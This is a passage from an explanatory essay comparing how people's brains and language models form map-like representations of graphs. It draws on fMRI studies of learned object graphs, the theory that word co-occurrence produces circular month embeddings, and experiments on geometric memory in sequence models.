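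This training was much more deliberate than the training in Garvert and colleagues' 2017 study. The researchers showed people the linked pairs, tested them on those pairs and had them navigate to target objects. A random walk of 100 pictures was only one of six tasks. The results are therefore better evidence about how a learned graph lasts than about how people learn one from a walk.

The first scan was on the fourth day, and the second was one to seven days later. Participants saw the objects in random order while the background changed often. About one time in eight, they had to say which of two objects was fewer steps from the one they had just seen. They answered correctly about 79% of the time in the first scan and did better in the second (p = 0.008).

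When the background stayed the same, responses in the left medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, reflected link distance (p = 0.03). This result averages over the graph in use and the other graph, and the region appeared to represent both, much as Llama's vectors contained both a grid and a ring when a prompt mixed them. Distances on the graph not in use influenced people's choices only about a tenth as much as distances on the graph in use. In the second scan, the effect for the graph in use was no longer detectable, but the change between scans wasn't significant, so this is poor evidence that the map had faded.

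The main result comes from moments when the background changed. Suppose a bed on the red graph comes just before a ring on the blue graph. The two objects may be far apart on both graphs, yet the bed's place on the red graph may be next to the ring's place on the blue one. In that case, a brain region that codes places regardless of the objects in them should respond less to the ring.

Responses in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, followed this distance between places (p = 0.003, corrected for searching the whole brain). The effect was stronger in the second scan than in the first (p = 0.02). It also grew in a region taken from an earlier study of grid-like signals (p = 0.03), a useful check because the researchers didn't pick that region from their own data. It did not grow significantly in the entorhinal cortex (p = 0.20). A second method, which compares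 patterns of activity across the region, gave a consistent result (p = 0.005), but it adds less evidence because it used the same scans and a region chosen because its responses had changed.

Baram and colleagues attribute the change to consolidation, the reorganisation of memories in the hours and days after learning. Practice could also explain it, because during the first scan people saw 544 more pictures and earned money for correct answers about the same graphs, and their answers improved afterwards. Scanning a second group twice on the same day would separate the two explanations. The researchers also tested only link distance, so we don't know whether this map is spectral.

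People's maps last longer than in-context ones. If consolidation is the right explanation, people's maps can also change after the lessons end, whereas a language model's representations don't change between prompts.

### Circles and timelines from word counts

Language models represent the months as a circle. Llama represents the days of the week the same way, and the circle in the usual order stayed visible when Park and colleagues gave it a shuffled week. Models don't need a prompt to teach them the order of the months, so they must have learned it in training. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such shapes from how often words appear near each other.

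Their proofs concern word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector:

1. Count how often each pair of words appears within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Call the resulting probability Pᵢⱼ, and call the words' individual probabilities Pᵢ and Pⱼ.
2. Compare this with chance by computing Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ). The entry is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and ⅔ for words that do so twice as often.
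3. Training approximately gives the words the strongest eigenvectors of M as coordinates, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.
4. Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how many months apart they are. Each row of this part of M is then the row above it shifted by one place, and its eigenvectors are waves around the year.
5. If the entries fall off steadily with the gap, the slowest waves are the strongest, and the first two draw a circle.

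The ring of six words shows the last step. If the entries are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ for words zero, one, two and three places apart, the hexagon has a weight of 1.125, and frequencies 2 and 3 each have a weight of 0.375. So word counts are another way to get the same hexagon.

Years form a line instead of a ring, and here the derivation leads directly to a Laplacian. Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two years falls off as exp(−distance/σ), where a larger σ means a slower decline. A table of such values is the inverse of the operation

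(1 − σ² d²/dx²) / 2σ

so the two have the same eigenvectors. On a row of words, multiplying by L gives twice a word's number minus the numbers of its two neighbours, which is the step-by-step version of −d²/dx². The slow patterns that have the least Laplacian energy are therefore the strongest patterns in the word counts. A wave with k as its rate of variation has the eigenvalue 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), so faster waves are weaker.

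The waves from the word counts resemble the eigenvectors of L but don't match them exactly at the ends of the line. The lowest non-constant eigenvector of L keeps rising until the last word, but the slowest wave from the word counts can start to fall before then. If σ is half the length of the timeline, the wave peaks 77% of the way from the middle to the end and then falls by about 10%.

To test the theory, the researchers trained word embeddings on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. In these embeddings, the months formed a circle, the years 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, and patterns varied slowly across the map of the United States. The internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B looked similar, although the proofs don't cover language models of this kind.

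The exceptions also make sense. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many articles. "May" is out of place because it is also a verb, but Gemma's later layers move it back towards the circle when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. For US states, Gemma's largest pattern reflected which names have two tokens, and the researchers left it out.

The researchers also set the count of how often each pair of months appears together to the level expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the correct order. Words like "ski" and "beach" make this possible, because each appears more often with some months than with others. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" weren't. Two words can therefore end up in the right places without being directly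 associated, as long as each is associated with other words that share the pattern.

This theory applies surprisingly well to the human experiments. If the text is a random walk, the co-occurrence count is a weighted sum of T, T², T³ and so on, like the successor representation but with different weights. Someone who only kept track of which pictures tend to appear near each other could therefore form a map much like the one Garvert and colleagues found. The signal they measured followed link distance better than the average delay between objects, which is some evidence against a plain record of timing. It doesn't clearly count against a map made from the strongest eigenvectors of the co-occurrence counts, because such a map isn't a plain record.

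Karkada and colleagues suggest that Llama may do something similar within a prompt, because their theory also produces a 4×4 grid with an accurate middle and distorted edges. The resemblance gives this hypothesis little support, since neighbour mixing produces a similar grid.

### Memorising a graph one link at a time

Ordinary text contains many overlapping clues about the order of the months. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) studied a case without such clues. They trained models on the links of a fixed graph, using examples of only two tokens, a node and one of its neighbours. No link can be inferred from the others, so the model has to memorise them all.

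A model could store a graph's links in a lookup table. Each node would have an arbitrary vector, and a separate matrix would record which vectors go together, so a plot of the vectors would not show the graph's structure. Alternatively, the model could arrange the vectors so that their positions record the links. The researchers found the second method, which they call geometric memory. On small rings, grids and other graphs, the plotted vectors resembled the graph.

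This happened in transformers, in Mamba (a sequence model that doesn't use attention) and in a simple network that also has no attention. Llama's in-context grid breaks up without its previous-token heads, but such heads can't produce the map in a network that has none. Maps in weights and in context can therefore look alike but have different causes.

The stored map can also help with harder questions. In one type of graph, thousands of separate paths lead out from a central node. The model had to name the first node on a path when given only the last one, several links away. Its training included this task for 75% of the paths, but only the individual links for the rest. On those remaining paths its accuracy reached 100% in some cases, while guessing among 10,000 paths would almost never succeed. When the researchers instead put a new graph of this type in each prompt, as a shuffled list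 of links, models did no better than chance even on small graphs. This shows that a graph can be much more useful in a model's weights than in its prompt, though the experiments didn't test how well Llama can use a map that it gets from a walk.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues rule out several obvious explanations for why the models form a map instead of a lookup table:

- The models don't need training on whole paths. The nodes of each path still clustered together when the model saw only single links.
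- The models aren't too small for a lookup table. When the researchers froze the vectors at arbitrary values, the small models memorised the links anyway.
- A lookup table isn't harder to find. On a small graph of paths it took two training steps, and the map took about 100.
- A lookup table isn't much more complex. For graphs with few links, it is at most about twice as complex as the map by the measures the researchers used.

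To see where the eigenvectors come from, they reduced the model to a single table of vectors and scored each pair of nodes by the dot product of their vectors. After training, these vectors lay along the low non-constant eigenvectors of L. The vectors had 100 dimensions, far more than the graph had nodes, but the model used only two for a ring or a grid.

At each training step, the change to the table is the table multiplied by a matrix that depends on the model's current errors. On the small graphs, the faster patterns gradually disappeared from the table, and the matrix came to multiply the remaining slow patterns by zero, so learning stopped. The researchers have only a partial proof of this, but it still helps explain why the vectors stay apart, which Park and colleagues' theorem had to assume. Training keeps them apart because a model that gave every node the same vector couldn't tell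 neighbours from other nodes.

The full transformers formed messier maps, which the researchers think are partly lookup tables. In some cases, linked nodes ended up far apart and nodes two links away ended up close together. This can happen with the ring of six, whose adjacency matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 for the hexagon and −2 for the alternating pattern. A model that can use negative eigenvalues will therefore give the alternating pattern more weight. Linking each word to itself adds 1 to every eigenvalue, which makes them 2 and −1 and puts the hexagon ahead. In the experiments, adding these links usually removed the alternating pattern. So even a model whose vectors are made of eigenvectors may not show a smooth map of the graph.

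Models can also store facts geometrically without anything like a Laplacian. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, 2026) trained a one-layer transformer to memorise random facts about a set of subjects. Each subject's vector became a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and another part of the model selected the attribute being queried.

### Which kind of learning do people's maps resemble?

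Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn against applying conclusions about in-context learning to learning in weights. For example, they say readers shouldn't confuse the spectral effect in Park and colleagues' work with their own. The human experiments have something in common with both kinds of learning.

| | Llama reading a walk | Network trained on links | People in the 2017 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
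| What changes | Activations | Weights | Probably connections between neurons |
| What the learner sees | A long walk | Separate pairs, repeated | A long walk |
| How long the map lasts | While the walk is in the prompt | Until further training changes it | At least until the next day |
| Is the map there when items come in random order? | Untested | Yes, because each node has its own fixed vector | Yes |

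The last two rows are the best argument for comparing people with trained weights. Karkada and colleagues' test of Gemma resembles the human scan in this respect, because each short prompt named one month and so gave no information about the order of the months.

Each of the 12 objects appeared about 130 times, and this repetition should also favour memory, judging by an experiment described in the review *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026). In that experiment, people and transformers learned to match images with labels. Both relied mainly on context when the data were varied and on memory when the data were repetitive.

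But Garvert and colleagues' participants may also have had a temporary map while they watched the walk on the first day, when nobody scanned them. A single transformer can learn both in context and in its weights. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses which properties of the training data lead to each kind of learning, and why in-context learning can fade with more training. A person could likewise hold a short-lived map during the walk and a lasting one afterwards.

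One objection to the comparison with weights is that language models learn from far more data than people do. Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia text has about 1.7 million times as many words as Garvert and colleagues' sequence had pictures. Llama's in-context grid takes about 1,000 words, which is much closer to the human experiment. The difference in data is a good reason not to equate people's maps with the circle of months. It matters less for in-weight learning in general, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues' small network formed its map in about 100 training steps, though one step can use many links.

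A more serious objection is that the learning rules differ. The networks learned by gradient descent, which adjusts every trainable weight to reduce prediction error. Nobody has shown that the brain learned these graphs this way, and Tacikowski and colleagues' recordings point to a possible role for replay.

Whether this difference matters depends on how much the data alone determine. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the word counts determine the best set of vectors, so any learning rule that finds it will produce the circle. In Noroozizadeh and colleagues' experiments, a lookup table and a map fit the training data equally well, and something about the learning process favours the map. In that case, the human result is weak evidence about networks, because the brain could favour maps for reasons that don't apply to gradient descent.

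The networks first formed a lookup table, and continued training then produced a map. The prefrontal map in Baram and colleagues' study also came late, but if it changed without further practice, something like replay would have to take the place of training, and the study didn't measure replay. The changes also differ in kind, because the networks went from separate links to a map of the same nodes, while people went on to represent the graph's shape independently of the objects.

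The last objection is that the human result adds no evidence for the mathematics. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from word counts without using any fact about brains, so their derivation would be just as strong if Garvert and colleagues had found nothing in the entorhinal cortex. Its main ingredient is also older than the human experiment. As Karkada and colleagues recount, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that a popular method for training word embeddings approximates a table of how often words appear together compared with chance. A reader in 2017 could therefore have predicted spectral features in trained word vectors from mathematics alone. The human result was more relevant to whether a learner that could simply memorise each link will form a map anyway, which this mathematics leaves open.
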